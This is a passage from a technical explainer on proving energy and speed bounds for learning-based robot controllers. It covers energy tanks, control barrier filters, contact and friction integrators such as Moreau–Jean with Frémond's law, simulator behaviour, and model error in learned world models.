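This is the agent's work weighted by the local stiffness $V''$. Suppose a one-kilogram mass moves between a region with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and a region with almost none. In each cycle, the agent puts in one joule where the stiffness is high and takes out one joule where it is low. The agent's net work is zero, but with time steps of a hundredth of a second, the simulated mass gains about 0.0017 joules per cycle. At one cycle per second, it gains 48 joules in eight hours.

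Training that rewards low motor energy use would favour such a cycle. If the model's friction were guaranteed to dissipate more than 0.0017 joules per cycle, it would cancel the gain. A discrete-gradient simulator doesn't produce the gain, because its energy changes only by the agent's work and the losses.

### Limits on force, power and work

Almost every robot has a limit on its motor forces, so this is the first limit an engineer might use. Suppose the agent can push a mass $m$ with at most a force $F$, and the potential energy is never negative. The speed is then at most $\sqrt{2E/m}$, so the energy grows at a rate of at most $F\sqrt{2E/m}$. Dividing by $2\sqrt{E}$ turns this into a constant limit on the growth of $\sqrt{E}$:

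$$\sqrt{E(T)} \le \sqrt{E(0)} + \frac{F\,T}{\sqrt{2m}}$$

A push of 20 newtons on a resting two-kilogram mass can produce at most 100 joules in one second. A constant push on a free mass reaches this bound, with a final speed of 10 metres per second, so the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions. For an arm with several joints, $F/\sqrt{2m}$ becomes the largest value of $\sqrt{u^{\top}M^{-1}u/2}$ over the permitted torques $u$ and reachable positions, where $M$ is the arm's inertia matrix.

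A limit $P$ on motor power gives $E(T) \le E(0) + PT$. A limit on the total work gives a bound that does not depend on the horizon $T$. The table compares the three bounds for a two-kilogram mass that starts at rest with no energy.

| Limit on the agent | Bound on energy | After 1 second | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of 20 N | $(FT)^2/2m$ | 100 J | 83 billion J |
| Power of 20 W | $PT$ | 20 J | 576,000 J |
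| Total work of 2 J | $W_{\max}$ | 2 J | 2 J |

The force limit is still useful for very short times. In the first fifth of a second it bounds the energy more tightly than the power limit does, and it determines how much energy can enter between two checks by the controller.

With guaranteed drag, the force limit can bound the energy over any horizon. If the model guarantees a drag of at least 40 newtons for each metre per second of speed, then 20 newtons can never push a free mass beyond half a metre per second. At that speed limit, the two-kilogram mass has at most a quarter of a joule of kinetic energy. Without such drag, a claim about a whole working day needs a limit on work or a controller that actively removes energy.

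### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a software counter that starts at a fixed amount of energy and subtracts the work the motors do. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) combined such tanks with reinforcement learning. The controller passes the agent's torques on unchanged while the tank's level is above a small reserve, and sets them to zero when the level falls to that reserve.

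The controller updates the level $e_k$ after every control interval:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - \max\left(0,\ w_k^{\top}(q_{k+1} - q_k)\right)$$

where $w_k$ contains the torques and $q_k$ the joint angles. If the torques stay constant during the interval and the position sensors sit at the motors, $w_k^{\top}(q_{k+1} - q_k)$ is exactly the work done, however long the interval is. It is also the expression for the work in the discrete-gradient simulator, so the engineer can keep the same account in the model and on the real machine.

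The maximum in the formula prevents the tank from refilling when the motors brake. If the tank could refill, a person pushing the arm against its motors could add energy that the agent could release later. Because it can't, the motors never add more than the initial budget, so if nobody pushes the robot, its energy stays below $E(0) + e_0$ for any horizon.

This cap has to allow for the controller checking the tank only at intervals. The controller can measure the work a command does only after the motors have done it. An agent pushing with 20 newtons at one metre per second can overdraw the tank by up to 0.4 joules at 50 checks per second, or 0.02 joules at 1,000 checks per second. The reserve has to be at least as large as the possible overdraft.

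Setting the torques to zero can be dangerous because a raised arm will fall. A three-kilogram mass that drops half a metre gains almost 15 joules of kinetic energy. The bound on total energy still holds because it includes gravitational potential energy, but the arm may exceed a speed limit. For training on a real robot, Zanella and colleagues suggest braking the joints when the tank is empty.

### Choosing the size of the tank

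A tank that is too small stops the robot mid-task. Zanella and colleagues call the smallest sufficient budget the task energy. They estimate it by running the trained agent for a number of episodes without an energy limit and taking the highest consumption. If the tank starts only slightly above this value, an empty tank is a sign that something unusual has happened. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the test runs, but an underestimate interrupts the task without weakening the energy cap.

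They tried this on a policy that another group had trained to open a door with a simulated Panda arm. The task energy was the most it used in any of 100 undisturbed episodes. When they added an external force field, the unrestricted agent kept using energy, while the tank cut the same agent off at its budget. They did not have to retrain or change the policy.

A tank that is too large satisfies the same theorem but provides almost no protection. A budget of 1,000 joules would let a two-kilogram object reach nearly 32 metres per second before the controller intervened. Zanella and colleagues point out that the tank has no effect on the robot's behaviour until it is empty, and they describe an oversized tank as a trick for proving passivity formally.

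For long tasks, even a well-sized tank can hold too much energy. Lifting a half-kilogram plate by 40 centimetres takes about two joules, so a tank for 200 plates needs about 400 joules. The tank rule lets the agent use all of it on one throw, which could launch a plate at about 40 metres per second. The engineer could instead use a two-joule tank and refill it after each plate, once the arm is at rest. This limits how much energy the motors can add at once, but the bound on total energy then grows with every refill, partly because the plates on the shelf store some of that energy.

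### Why passivity is not safety

The example of the plates shows a general weakness of passivity as a safety criterion. Passivity restricts a system to the energy it has received and stored, but doesn't limit how much it can store. A compressed spring and a heavy pan on the edge of a high shelf are both passive. Zanella and colleagues note that people sometimes equate safety with passivity, although the two are distinct.

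Machines can also be safe without being passive. A slow conveyor belt with a weak motor may add energy to boxes all day without moving fast enough to hurt anyone. A walking robot has to keep adding energy to make up for its losses, so it would eventually stop if its energy tank never refilled.

Passivity does protect against surprises in the environment. If a passive robot touches any other passive system, such as a door with an unknown spring, the two together cannot generate energy. Zanella and colleagues cite a converse result that for any robot that is not passive, some passive environment makes the combination unstable. This protection matters when the verifier's world model doesn't describe everything the robot might touch, but the verifier still needs a separate limit on the amount of energy.

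### Capping energy as the robot moves

A control barrier function can provide that limit by restricting the energy at every moment, whatever the agent has spent so far. The filter of Califano and colleagues, which caps an arm's kinetic energy $K$, allows the net power into the arm to be at most

$$\dot K \le \gamma\,(K_{\max} - K)$$

where $\gamma$ is the gain. With a gain of 50 per second and a tenth of a joule left below the cap, the motors may add energy at five watts. At the cap they may add none. Califano and colleagues proved that the filter's correction never adds energy to the arm, so a passive controller remains passive behind it.

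Califano and colleagues tested the filter on a real Panda arm, with 1,000 control updates per second. In the first experiment, the arm's target jumped sideways by 40 centimetres. The arm's kinetic energy reached 2.3 joules without the filter and stayed within the one-joule cap with it. In the second, they tied the hand down with a string under 50 newtons of tension and then released it. The controller behaves like a spring between the hand and its target, and this virtual spring held about 6.25 joules. Without the filter, the arm reached about 1.7 joules of kinetic energy. With the filter at its highest gain of 50, the kinetic energy briefly went slightly over the cap, which they attribute to the motors' limited ability to follow rapid torque changes. At lower gains, the kinetic energy stayed well below the cap.

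In a third experiment, a person pushed the arm by hand, with the cap at 0.3 joules. The arm exceeded the cap both with and without an estimate of the person's force in the filter, but by less with the estimate. The experiments support the method as a practical safeguard but show that the mathematical guarantee does not fully carry over to real motors and sensors.

One reason is that the proof assumes continuous control. Suppose a free mass moves at the cap and the agent pushes at right angles to its motion. At that instant the push delivers no power, so the filter allows it. But if the controller holds the force for an interval $h_c$, the mass picks up sideways speed and gains $(F h_c)^2/2m$ of energy. The filter responds at the next update by removing energy, and the excess settles at

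$$\Delta K = \frac{F^2 h_c}{2m\gamma}$$

provided that $\gamma h_c$ is at most one and the motors are strong enough. For 20 newtons, two kilograms and a gain of 50 per second, the excess is 0.002 joules with 1,000 updates per second and 0.04 joules with 50. The larger value is almost a third of the 0.13 joules that a clamped hand can safely absorb.

Other barrier functions make the energy limit depend on the robot's position. Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames (2020), in *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems*, require

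$$K \le \alpha_e\, d(q)$$

where $d(q)$ is positive in safe positions and zero at the edge of the forbidden region. If $d$ is the distance to that edge, then $\alpha_e$ is a force. It is the braking force that brings the robot to rest exactly at the edge. With $\alpha_e$ at two newtons, the robot may have one joule at a distance of half a metre and must stop when the distance reaches zero. The engineer should choose a value that the motors can deliver in addition to any other load.

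The filter needs the arm's inertia and the force of gravity, but not the complicated forces that arise when several joints turn at once. Singletary and colleagues' simulations of a six-joint arm show why including energy is worthwhile. They first tried a barrier that assumes the arm follows velocity commands instantly. With that barrier, the arm avoided an obstacle at gains between 0.5 and 1 but not at gains between 2 and 3. The energy-based version has a proof that covers the moving arm, assuming a motor at every joint and a controller that acts continuously.

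A filter can also add energy. In *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024) calculate the power that a barrier-based filter puts into a machine. If the barrier requires the total energy to stay below a value, the filter removes energy whenever the machine is above it. If the barrier requires the energy to stay above a value, the filter adds energy until the machine reaches it, which could help a robot keep walking. Either device can be called a "safety filter", so an energy account for the agent has to include the work done by its filter.

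### Learning with an energy budget

An agent that trains without an energy budget may depend on energy it won't have later. Zanella and colleagues trained agents to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright, some with an energy tank and some without. With a tank, a training episode ended when the tank ran out. Both groups reached about the same reward, but the agents without a tank consumed up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The agents with a tank learned more slowly but needed less energy for the task in the end.

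If the episode ends when the tank is empty and the reward is negative at every step, an agent can improve its score by emptying the tank as fast as possible. Zanella and colleagues therefore used a reward that is never negative.

In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) compared teaching an agent about an energy budget with enforcing one. Their robot had to find its way through a maze by touch. The agent chose small movements and the stiffness of the virtual spring that pulled the hand along. Training episodes ended if the agent broke a force limit, used up its budget of 4 to 10 joules or, in some versions, drew energy faster than a set rate.

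Training with energy limits made the agents use less energy but did not guarantee that they would stay within those limits. In 300 test episodes, agents trained with a four-joule budget exceeded it 26 times. Agents trained without energy limits solved the maze every time, but consistently exceeded the permitted rate once Zhang and colleagues began checking it. With a filter that enforced a six-joule budget and a maximum rate of half a watt, no agent exceeded either limit.

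Zhang and colleagues left the filter out during training because it would hide the agent's violations from the agent and change the effect of its actions. Zanella and colleagues had trained with the tank in place. For a safety claim, this choice matters less than whether the filter is present in operation, because the proof depends on the filter.

The energy bound we can prove also depends on the filter's design. When the tank in Zhang and colleagues' controller is empty, the controller stops the agent from increasing the spring's stiffness but leaves the spring active. The agent can still do work by moving the spring's target, so this rule alone does not give an energy cap that is independent of the horizon.

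On a real Panda arm, every agent trained with energy limits succeeded in all three of its trials. The agent trained without them failed once, when it pushed too hard at a turn. According to the paper's text, the filter kept the robot passive during the failed trial, but the behaviour is described as non-passive in a caption. If the text is right, the trial is an example of a passive robot applying too much force.

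Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, used a stricter tank. It drains whenever the robot exchanges power in either direction, and it scales commands down before they can exceed the power limit or the remaining budget. With a command that would deliver the power $p$ over an interval $\Delta t$, the scaling factor is at most

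$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P_{\max}}{p},\ \frac{e}{p\,\Delta t}\right)$$

where $e$ is the level of the tank. This avoids the overdraft as long as the predicted power is correct.

In a real maze, an agent that planned smooth movements succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 60% for an agent with the same tank that chose a new velocity at every step. The measured power still exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time for the first agent and 3.1% for the second. A verifier therefore could not use the power budget as a strict limit in the energy account, although Huang and colleagues describe it as reliably enforced. The filter calculates power from the force it commands, whereas the overload figures use the force at the wrist, and the two can differ sharply when the tool meets a wall between updates.

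## Checking the bound when objects touch

A robot that puts away dishes touches objects frequently, and its simulator has to compute those contacts. The theorem behind the energy bound assumes that forces can be differentiated many times and that the time step is constant and short compared with the period of the fastest vibration in the system. Every common method of simulating contact violates at least one of these assumptions.

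In hard contact, solid bodies cannot overlap. A ball dropped from one metre reaches the floor at 4.4 metres per second and is moving upwards an instant later, so its velocity jumps. The floor acts as a potential that is zero above the surface and infinite below it. The series for the modified energy needs derivatives of this potential, which do not exist at the surface.

Some simulators stop at the exact moment of impact, reverse the velocity and then finish the step. The forces are smooth between impacts, but each impact splits a step into two shorter ones, so the time step is no longer constant.

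Soft contact replaces the jump with a stiff spring that pushes overlapping bodies apart. If the spring has a stiffness of a million newtons per metre, a one-kilogram body vibrates at 1,000 radians per second, and a bounce lasts about three milliseconds. De Klerk, Shire and colleagues (2021) use such springs to simulate granular materials in *A Variational Integrator for the Discrete Element Method*. They point out that the time step must be much shorter than a single contact, although the simulation may cover a period many orders of magnitude longer.

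Even a short step does not fully restore the theorem, because the spring switches on abruptly. While a body stays attached to a spring, leapfrog's energy error rises and falls without accumulating. A contact, however, can end while the error is large. The size of the remaining error follows from the quantity that the method conserves on a spring, although this calculation does not come from a published source. Let $s$ be the fraction of a step between the first touch and the next force calculation, and $s'$ the same fraction after the bodies separate. When a body bounces off a fixed spring, drift-kick-drift leapfrog changes its kinetic energy $K$ by the factor

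$$\frac{K_{\text{after}}}{K_{\text{before}}} = \frac{1 - \tau^2 s(1-s)}{1 - \tau^2 s'(1-s')}$$

where $\tau$ is again the time step multiplied by the frequency. At $\tau = 0.1$, one bounce can add or remove up to 0.25% of the energy. With random timing, the gains and losses mostly cancel. But an agent that learned to time its contacts to a fraction of a step could collect the gain on every bounce and double the energy in about 300 bounces.

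### Contact forces inserted into a symplectic rule

In *Geometric Numerical Integration of Inequality Constrained, Nonsmooth Hamiltonian Systems*, Kaufman and Pai (2010) proved that one-step symplectic methods that treat hard contact forces like any other force cannot in general conserve energy, even approximately.

The proof depends on what determines the size of the contact force. In each step, the rule evaluates the force at a fixed point between the old and new positions, such as the midpoint. The force can act only if that point lies exactly on the surface, so it must be as large as needed to put the point there. Its size therefore depends on where the body is when the step begins and not on the body's energy, and the resulting energy error need not shrink with the time step.

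Kaufman and Pai illustrated this with a ball dropped from one metre, an example from the mathematician David Stewart. They used the implicit midpoint rule and evaluated the contact force at the midpoint of the step. In a single run, some bounces lost energy and others gained it.

If we ignore gravity during the bounce, the range of possible rebound speeds follows from the rule itself. Suppose the ball falls at speed $w$, and the first step with a contact force starts at height $s\,h\,w$, where $s$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ because the rule keeps only the midpoints above the floor. The rule puts the midpoint on the floor, which gives the ball an upward velocity of $w(1-4s)$. If $s$ is greater than one sixth, the ball is still too far below the floor, and a second correction changes the velocity to $w(8s-1)$. The rebound speed can therefore be anywhere from a third of the impact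 speed to three times it. A ball dropped from one metre could rise to 11 centimetres or to nine metres, and a shorter time step does not narrow the range.

If the rule instead evaluates the contact force at the end of the step, the same calculation gives a rebound speed between zero and $w$. Kaufman and Pai's runs with this version only lost energy, but small changes in the starting height changed how much they lost. Many engineers prefer this version because it appears safe. But in another of Kaufman and Pai's tests, two spheres should have bounced off each other while circling a common centre. This version first removed the bouncing, and the spheres then circled in constant contact while their energy slowly grew. A scheme that loses energy at impacts may create energy later in the same run, so a verifier needs a proof, not just a test in which the energy fell.

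### Stopping at each impact

Collision integrators are simulators that locate each impact and divide the step there. They reverse the velocity in a way that conserves energy, so a single bounce is accurate. But leapfrog has a different modified energy for each step length, so errors can accumulate as the step length changes.

Kaufman and Pai tested this on a pogo stick made of two equal masses joined by a vertical spring, bouncing on the floor. With leapfrog and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the energy in the collision integrator grew and then blew up after 546 simulated seconds. When they made each reflection conserve the leading terms of the modified energy instead of $H$, the energy blew up after 713 seconds. Their own method ran for 100,000 seconds, or a million steps, and its energy stayed within a fixed band.

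Their method always takes full steps. Before each one, it predicts whether the lower mass would pass through the floor. If so, it reverses the mass's velocity at the start of the step, which makes the mass turn round slightly too early. At one metre per second and a step of 0.1 seconds, the mass can turn up to ten centimetres above the floor. A verifier could therefore wrongly conclude that the space just above a surface is out of reach.

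Kaufman and Pai proved that the method is symplectic and conserves momentum on smooth stretches, including sliding along a surface. Each reflection conserves the chosen energy function by construction. In experiments, they observed good long-term energy behaviour across many impacts, but they did not prove it. They conjecture that the modified energies of successive smooth stretches can be joined into one.

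A reflection can conserve $H$ and still change $\tilde H$. This does not happen with a single ball, because leapfrog's modified energy stays the same when all velocities reverse. On the pogo stick, only the lower mass reverses, which changes how fast the spring is being compressed, and the correction term in $\tilde H$ depends on that rate. Each impact could therefore add $2\delta$ to the energy margin needed in the first-exit argument, where $\delta$ is the largest difference between $\tilde H$ and $H$. After a thousand impacts, the margin would have to be $2{,}000\,\delta$, even if the energy in test runs never left a narrow band.

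Collision integrators also have a practical problem because they handle impacts one at a time. A ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at each bounce makes infinitely many bounces in a finite time, and a stack of plates has many contacts at once. Kaufman and Pai's method can handle simultaneous contacts, but they tested it on at most six bodies, without friction.

### A scheme that cannot create energy

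A safety claim needs a limit that the simulated energy never exceeds, but the energy doesn't have to stay constant. The Moreau–Jean time-integration scheme can provide such a limit, as Acary (2014) proved for frictionless contact in *Energy conservation and dissipation properties of time-integration methods for the nonsmooth elastodynamics*.

The scheme doesn't locate impacts. For each step it calculates the total impulse $P$ that a contact delivers, whether the contact is a sudden blow or a steady push. With the notation $x_{k+\theta} = (1-\theta)x_k + \theta x_{k+1}$ for a weighted average over the step, the equations are

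$$M(v_{k+1}-v_k) = h\left(F_{k+\theta} - Kq_{k+\theta} - Cv_{k+\theta}\right) + GP_{k+1}, \qquad q_{k+1} = q_k + h\,v_{k+\theta}$$

Here $M$, $K$ and $C$ contain the masses, stiffnesses and damping, $F$ contains the outside forces, including the motors, and $G$ contains the directions of the contacts. The coefficient of restitution $e$ is the speed at which two bodies separate divided by the speed at which they approached. It lies between 0 for no rebound and 1 for a perfect one. If $U$ is the velocity of separation at a closed contact, the scheme requires

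$$U_{k+1} \ge -e\,U_k, \qquad P_{k+1} \ge 0$$

with equality in at least one of the two. A contact can therefore push but never pull, and it pushes only as hard as the rebound requires.

Acary then works out the change in total energy $E$ over one step:

$$E_{k+1} - E_k = W^{\text{ext}} + W^{\text{damp}} - \left(\theta - \tfrac12\right) D + U_{k+\theta}^{\top}P_{k+1}$$

$W^{\text{ext}}$ is the work of the outside forces and $W^{\text{damp}}$ the work of the damping, which is never positive. If $\Delta v$ and $\Delta q$ are the changes in velocity and position over the step, then $D = \Delta v^{\top} M\,\Delta v + \Delta q^{\top} K\,\Delta q$. This is never negative, so the third term cannot add energy if $\theta$ is at least one half. At a contact that delivers an impulse, $U_{k+1} = -e\,U_k$, and the last term becomes $(1-\theta(1+e))\,U_kP_{k+1}$. Since the bodies were approaching, $U_k$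 is not positive, and this term cannot add energy if $\theta \le 1/(1+e)$. The result is

$$E_{k+1} - E_k \le W^{\text{ext}} + W^{\text{damp}} \qquad \text{if } \tfrac12 \le \theta \le \frac{1}{1+e}$$

where $e$ is the largest coefficient of restitution in the model.

For a verifier, this inequality is simpler to use than the theorem on modified energy. It holds for any step size and any number of impacts, with no band around the energy and no exponential time limit. The outside work is force times the change in position, the same expression that an energy tank uses. Apart from solver and rounding errors, the energy condition in the first-exit argument reduces to $E_0 + W_{\max} \le E_1$. The verifier still has to show that no single step can jump to another piece of the sublevel set. With $\theta = \tfrac12$, the inequality also holds for every restitution coefficient up to 1, so the engineer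 does not have to measure it for each plate.

The proof requires linear dynamics, in which masses, stiffnesses and contact directions stay constant, so it doesn't cover a robot arm whose inertia depends on its joint angles. The scheme also controls velocities but not positions, so bodies can overlap by an amount proportional to the time step. At one metre per second and a step of one millisecond, the overlap is up to about a millimetre. Correcting the overlap can undo the guarantee, because lifting a one-kilogram body by a millimetre adds about 0.01 joules of potential energy, possibly at every impact. Acary notes that no algorithm meets the contact conditions for both position and velocity while also conserving energy.

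### Friction during an impact

With friction, a simulator can create energy even if it solves its equations exactly. Under Coulomb's law, the friction force is at most a fixed multiple $\mu$ of the force pressing the surfaces together, and it opposes the sliding. Sliding can change direction during an impact, so the law must be applied to a particular sliding velocity, usually the one after the impact. If the sliding reverses, friction then pushes in the direction of the original motion and can add energy.

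The best-known case is a puzzle that Thomas Kane published in 1984 (Acary and Collins-Craft, 2025, *On the Moreau–Jean scheme with the Frémond impact law*). A double pendulum hits a rough surface and leaves with more energy than it had before the impact, although the restitution and friction laws both look reasonable.

A falling rod shows the same effect. Suppose a one-kilogram, one-metre rod, tilted at 45 degrees, falls at one metre per second and moves sideways at 0.8 metres per second, without rotating and with its lower end trailing. The restitution coefficient is 1 and $\mu$ is 0.2. The impact reverses the lower end's sliding, from 0.8 metres per second forwards to 0.11 metres per second backwards. Friction opposes the backward sliding, so its impulse points forwards. The rod's energy rises from 0.82 to 0.88 joules. Reducing the time step would not help, because the simulation would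 converge to a law that creates energy.

Acary and Collins-Craft replaced this law with one based on Michel Frémond's work, in which friction opposes the average of the sliding velocities before and after the impact. The work done by an impulse is the impulse times this average velocity, so friction can never add energy. The rod's sliding still reverses, but the energy falls from 0.82 to 0.81 joules. *The Maximum Dissipation Principle in Rigid-Body Dynamics with Purely Inelastic Impacts* (2017) had also concluded that Coulomb's law needs substantial changes before it applies to impulses, if friction is to dissipate as much energy as possible.

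When the Moreau–Jean scheme uses Frémond's law, the energy inequality holds under the same condition on $\theta$ for any friction coefficient and any number of interacting contacts. Again, Acary and Collins-Craft proved this only for linear dynamics.

In their tests, the older law easily created energy. A simulated square block rocking on its corners gained energy at the second, third, sixth and eighth impacts under that law, but never under the new scheme. When an elastic plastic block was pushed back and forth on a surface, friction added energy at some contact points under the older scheme, even with a restitution coefficient of zero, but the rest of the block dissipated enough to keep the total stable.

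In a final test that the proof does not cover, a rock about five metres across hit a masonry wall whose blocks could rotate freely in three dimensions. Friction occasionally added energy even under the new scheme, though about a thousand times less than under the old one. Acary and Collins-Craft attribute this to the large time step and the solver tolerance of $10^{-4}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ in most of their other tests. A verifier therefore has to include the solver's error in the energy account even when the scheme has a proof.

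Frémond's law has some experimental support. Acary and Collins-Craft cite impact tests in which Coulomb's relation held for the average of the sliding velocities before and after impact, but not for the velocity after impact alone. They also accept that the law doesn't suit every material. When friction is strong enough to hold the contact, the law makes this average zero, so the sliding reverses instead of stopping. A simulation can therefore stay within the energy limit and still send an object in the wrong direction.

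### Contact in current robotics simulators

An engineer checking a robot is more likely to use MuJoCo, Drake, PhysX or Newton than a research implementation of the Moreau–Jean scheme. A verifier cannot assume that any of these four simulators satisfies an inequality like Acary's. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compares the main contact models and finds that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

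MuJoCo and Drake come closest to a one-sided guarantee. According to *Lodos* (2026), a paper on simulating contact between detailed shapes, both find the contact forces by solving an optimisation problem. In the simplest version, the solution is the set of forces, within the limits of friction, that leaves the least kinetic energy after the step. Zero force is always permitted, so in this version contact can't raise the kinetic energy above what it would have been without contact. But this version doesn't push overlapping bodies apart, because that would require adding energy. The full problem has further terms that this argument doesn't cover.

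*Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates* (Brüdigam, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2023) describes MuJoCo's constraints as springs with dampers and says that Drake lets bodies overlap. It also criticises the integrators in both simulators for unrealistic energy behaviour.

*A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) reports an energy gain in MuJoCo when simulating a 34-gram sphere pushing a 0.8-kilogram block. MuJoCo and the paper's own simulator agreed while the block stayed in place. In a scene where an oblique impact tipped the block up, the block in MuJoCo repeatedly sank into the ground and its kinetic energy rose rapidly. This is one scene from the developers of a competing method, and different settings might give a different result, but it shows that a verifier cannot assume such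 gains won't occur.

Overlap also affects which starting states are safe to allow. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, cites a test in which a humanoid fell to the floor. In MuJoCo, the robot overlapped the floor by tens of millimetres, while in Dojo, a simulator with hard contact, it stayed above the floor. A contact spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre stores five joules when compressed by one centimetre. If the allowed starting states include overlapping bodies, the energy calculation has to include this stored energy.

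*ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes that PhysX, like Bullet, was designed mainly for games and animation, where motion has to look plausible. PhysX is popular in robot learning because it can run thousands of simulations in parallel on graphics processors. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) classes PhysX's contact solvers as iterative methods, which improve an approximate answer in repeated passes. If such a solver stops early, it leaves an error in the contact forces, and the masonry test suggests that this error can create energy.

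For Newton, an engineer has to specify the solver. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a framework for training robots, lists several, including a reimplementation of MuJoCo, a simple semi-implicit Euler method and a planned solver called Kamino for machines with closed loops. These solvers treat contact differently, so an energy test of one is weak evidence about the others. *Kamino* (2026) reports that all the Newton solvers in its tests ran in single precision, whereas the standard version of MuJoCo uses double precision.

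An engineer can at least measure the energy balance in any of these simulators by subtracting the motors' work at each step from the change in total energy, including energy stored in contact springs. Any positive remainder is energy that the simulator created. The test should include oblique impacts in which the sliding reverses, because a block dropped flat may never reveal the problem.

### When the simulation loses too much energy

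An upper bound on energy remains valid even if the simulator loses energy too quickly, but the simulated speeds will be too low. Suppose a real ball has a restitution coefficient of 0.8. Dropped from one metre, it rebounds at 3.5 metres per second. A simulator that evaluates the contact force at the end of each step might show no rebound at all. An engineer who relied on that simulated speed would conclude that a hand above the ball is safe. The ball's starting energy limits its speed to 4.4 metres per second, which is above the real rebound speed.

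Numerical damping has the same effect between impacts. In the Moreau–Jean scheme, any $\theta$ above one half removes energy from every vibration. For the one-kilogram mass on its spring, with a step of 0.01 seconds and $\theta = 0.6$, the simulated mass loses 86% of its energy in ten seconds, and its top speed falls from 1 metre per second to 0.37. With this $\theta$, the energy inequality still holds for restitution coefficients up to about 0.67, so checking it doesn't reveal that the speeds are wrong.

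Putting the lost energy back doesn't necessarily correct the speeds. *Modification of Moreau-Jean's Scheme for Energy Conservation in Inelastic Impact Dynamics* (Yoong, Acary and Legrand, 2017) proposes balancing the energy lost at an impact by changing the velocities of masses that are not in contact. This keeps the total energy constant, but the algorithm determines which masses receive the energy. A verifier interested in one object still needs the limit based on the total energy.

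The engineer should therefore calculate the speed limit from the highest starting energy and the most work the agent is allowed to do, not from the work recorded in the simulation. The recorded work can be too low, because a motor pushing with a given force covers less distance each second if the simulated object moves too slowly. An energy tank avoids this problem because it limits the work on the real machine, however fast the object moves.

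## Carrying the bound from the model to the real system

An energy tank limits what real motors do, but most of the bounds so far describe a model. Two errors separate simulated motion from real motion. Integrator error is the gap between the simulated states and the exact solution of the model's equations. Model error is the gap between those equations and the machine. With leapfrog and a step of a hundredth of a second, the energy of the one-kilogram spring rises by at most 0.25%. Halving the step cuts this to 0.06%, but changing the step size doesn't correct model error, such as a wrong mass entered by the engineer.

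The energy theorem controls only integrator error. Model error has bounds of its own, but they are often too weak to use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, prove that the predicted and true states at time $t$ differ by at most

$$e^{Lt}\,(d_0 + t\,\varepsilon)$$

as long as both stay in a fixed region. Here $d_0$ is the difference at the start, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the model's rates of change, and $L$ measures how strongly those rates respond to a change in the state. For the spring, $L$ is 10 per second in units that treat position and momentum alike, so the exponential factor reaches about 22,000 after one second. Energy is easier to bound, because a force missing from the model can change the real energy only by doing work.

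### Parameters, forces and stored energy

Suppose the model gives an object a mass of 0.8 kilograms when the real mass is one kilogram. The model then understates the kinetic energy at any given speed by a fifth, so a filter that caps the calculated energy at one joule would let the real energy reach 1.25 joules. The same error is harmless when the engineer calculates a speed from a known energy, because the model overstates the speed. With half a joule, it gives 1.12 metres per second, while the real object can reach only 1. No single value of the mass is therefore cautious for both calculations. The verifier needs a range, using the highest mass to calculate energy from speed and the lowest to calculate speed from energy.

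A model can also leave out a force. If a bench tilts by three degrees and the model treats it as level, an extra force of about one newton acts on a two-kilogram trolley. After rolling one metre, the trolley has gained one joule, about eight times what a clamped hand can safely absorb. If a force of that size always pushed along the direction of motion, the growth formula for bounded forces would allow 25 joules after ten seconds.

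The largest errors come from stored energy that nobody put in the model. An AA battery holds roughly 10 kilojoules, or about two ampere-hours at a little over one volt. If the model treats a battery-powered whisk as an inert block, the simulator can conserve the block's energy and still leave out the battery's, which is 20,000 times the half joule in the spring. An engineer has to notice the battery before adding a margin for it, but that margin can be much smaller than the battery's total energy because a small motor releases the energy slowly. A one-watt motor adds at most ten joules in ten seconds.

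### Learned energy and physical energy

Learned world models can contain all of these errors at once, because training determines the energy function as well as its parameters. Wang and colleagues tested how much a conserved energy helps such models. They simulated three bodies attracting each other through gravity that was slightly softened at short distances, and trained five networks to predict the next state from the current one. Each network then predicted 2,000 steps on its own, 100 times the length of the training sequences.

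One network had no physical structure. Two others used the same design with a training penalty for changing the true physical energy. A neural ODE learned the rates of change, and a standard Runge–Kutta integrator turned them into motion. The symplectic model learned an energy function and used a leapfrog integrator. All five models had about 138,000 parameters. The table lists the typical error in the true energy, as a multiple of the starting energy, and the number of runs that ended in values the computer could not represent.

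| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 of 192 |
| Weak energy penalty | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 of 192 |
| Strong energy penalty | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Symplectic | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

The symplectic model was the only one whose error stayed below 10,000 in every run. But the neural ODE was five times more accurate at 100 steps, and the symplectic model's true energy was off by 710% after 2,000 steps. A robot simulator running at 1,000 steps per second reaches that point in two seconds, so a verifier could not have used any of these models to bound the energy over a working day.

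The 710% error does not contradict the energy theorem. Leapfrog nearly conserves a modified version of the learned energy $H_\theta$, and the physical energy $E$ is a different function. If the two differ by at most $\Delta$ at every state in a region, then any run that stays there satisfies

$$|E(x_n) - E(x_0)| \le |H_\theta(x_n) - H_\theta(x_0)| + 2\Delta$$

The theorem makes the first term on the right small. Training would have to make $\Delta$ small, but low single-step error does not ensure that $\Delta$ is small at states outside the training data. A simulation with the true forces drifted by only about 1%, which suggests that the learned energy caused most of the error. Wang and colleagues also point out that a neural network's potential energy need not rise at large distances. Its sublevel sets may therefore be unbounded, in which case the first-exit argument has no closed region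 to apply to.

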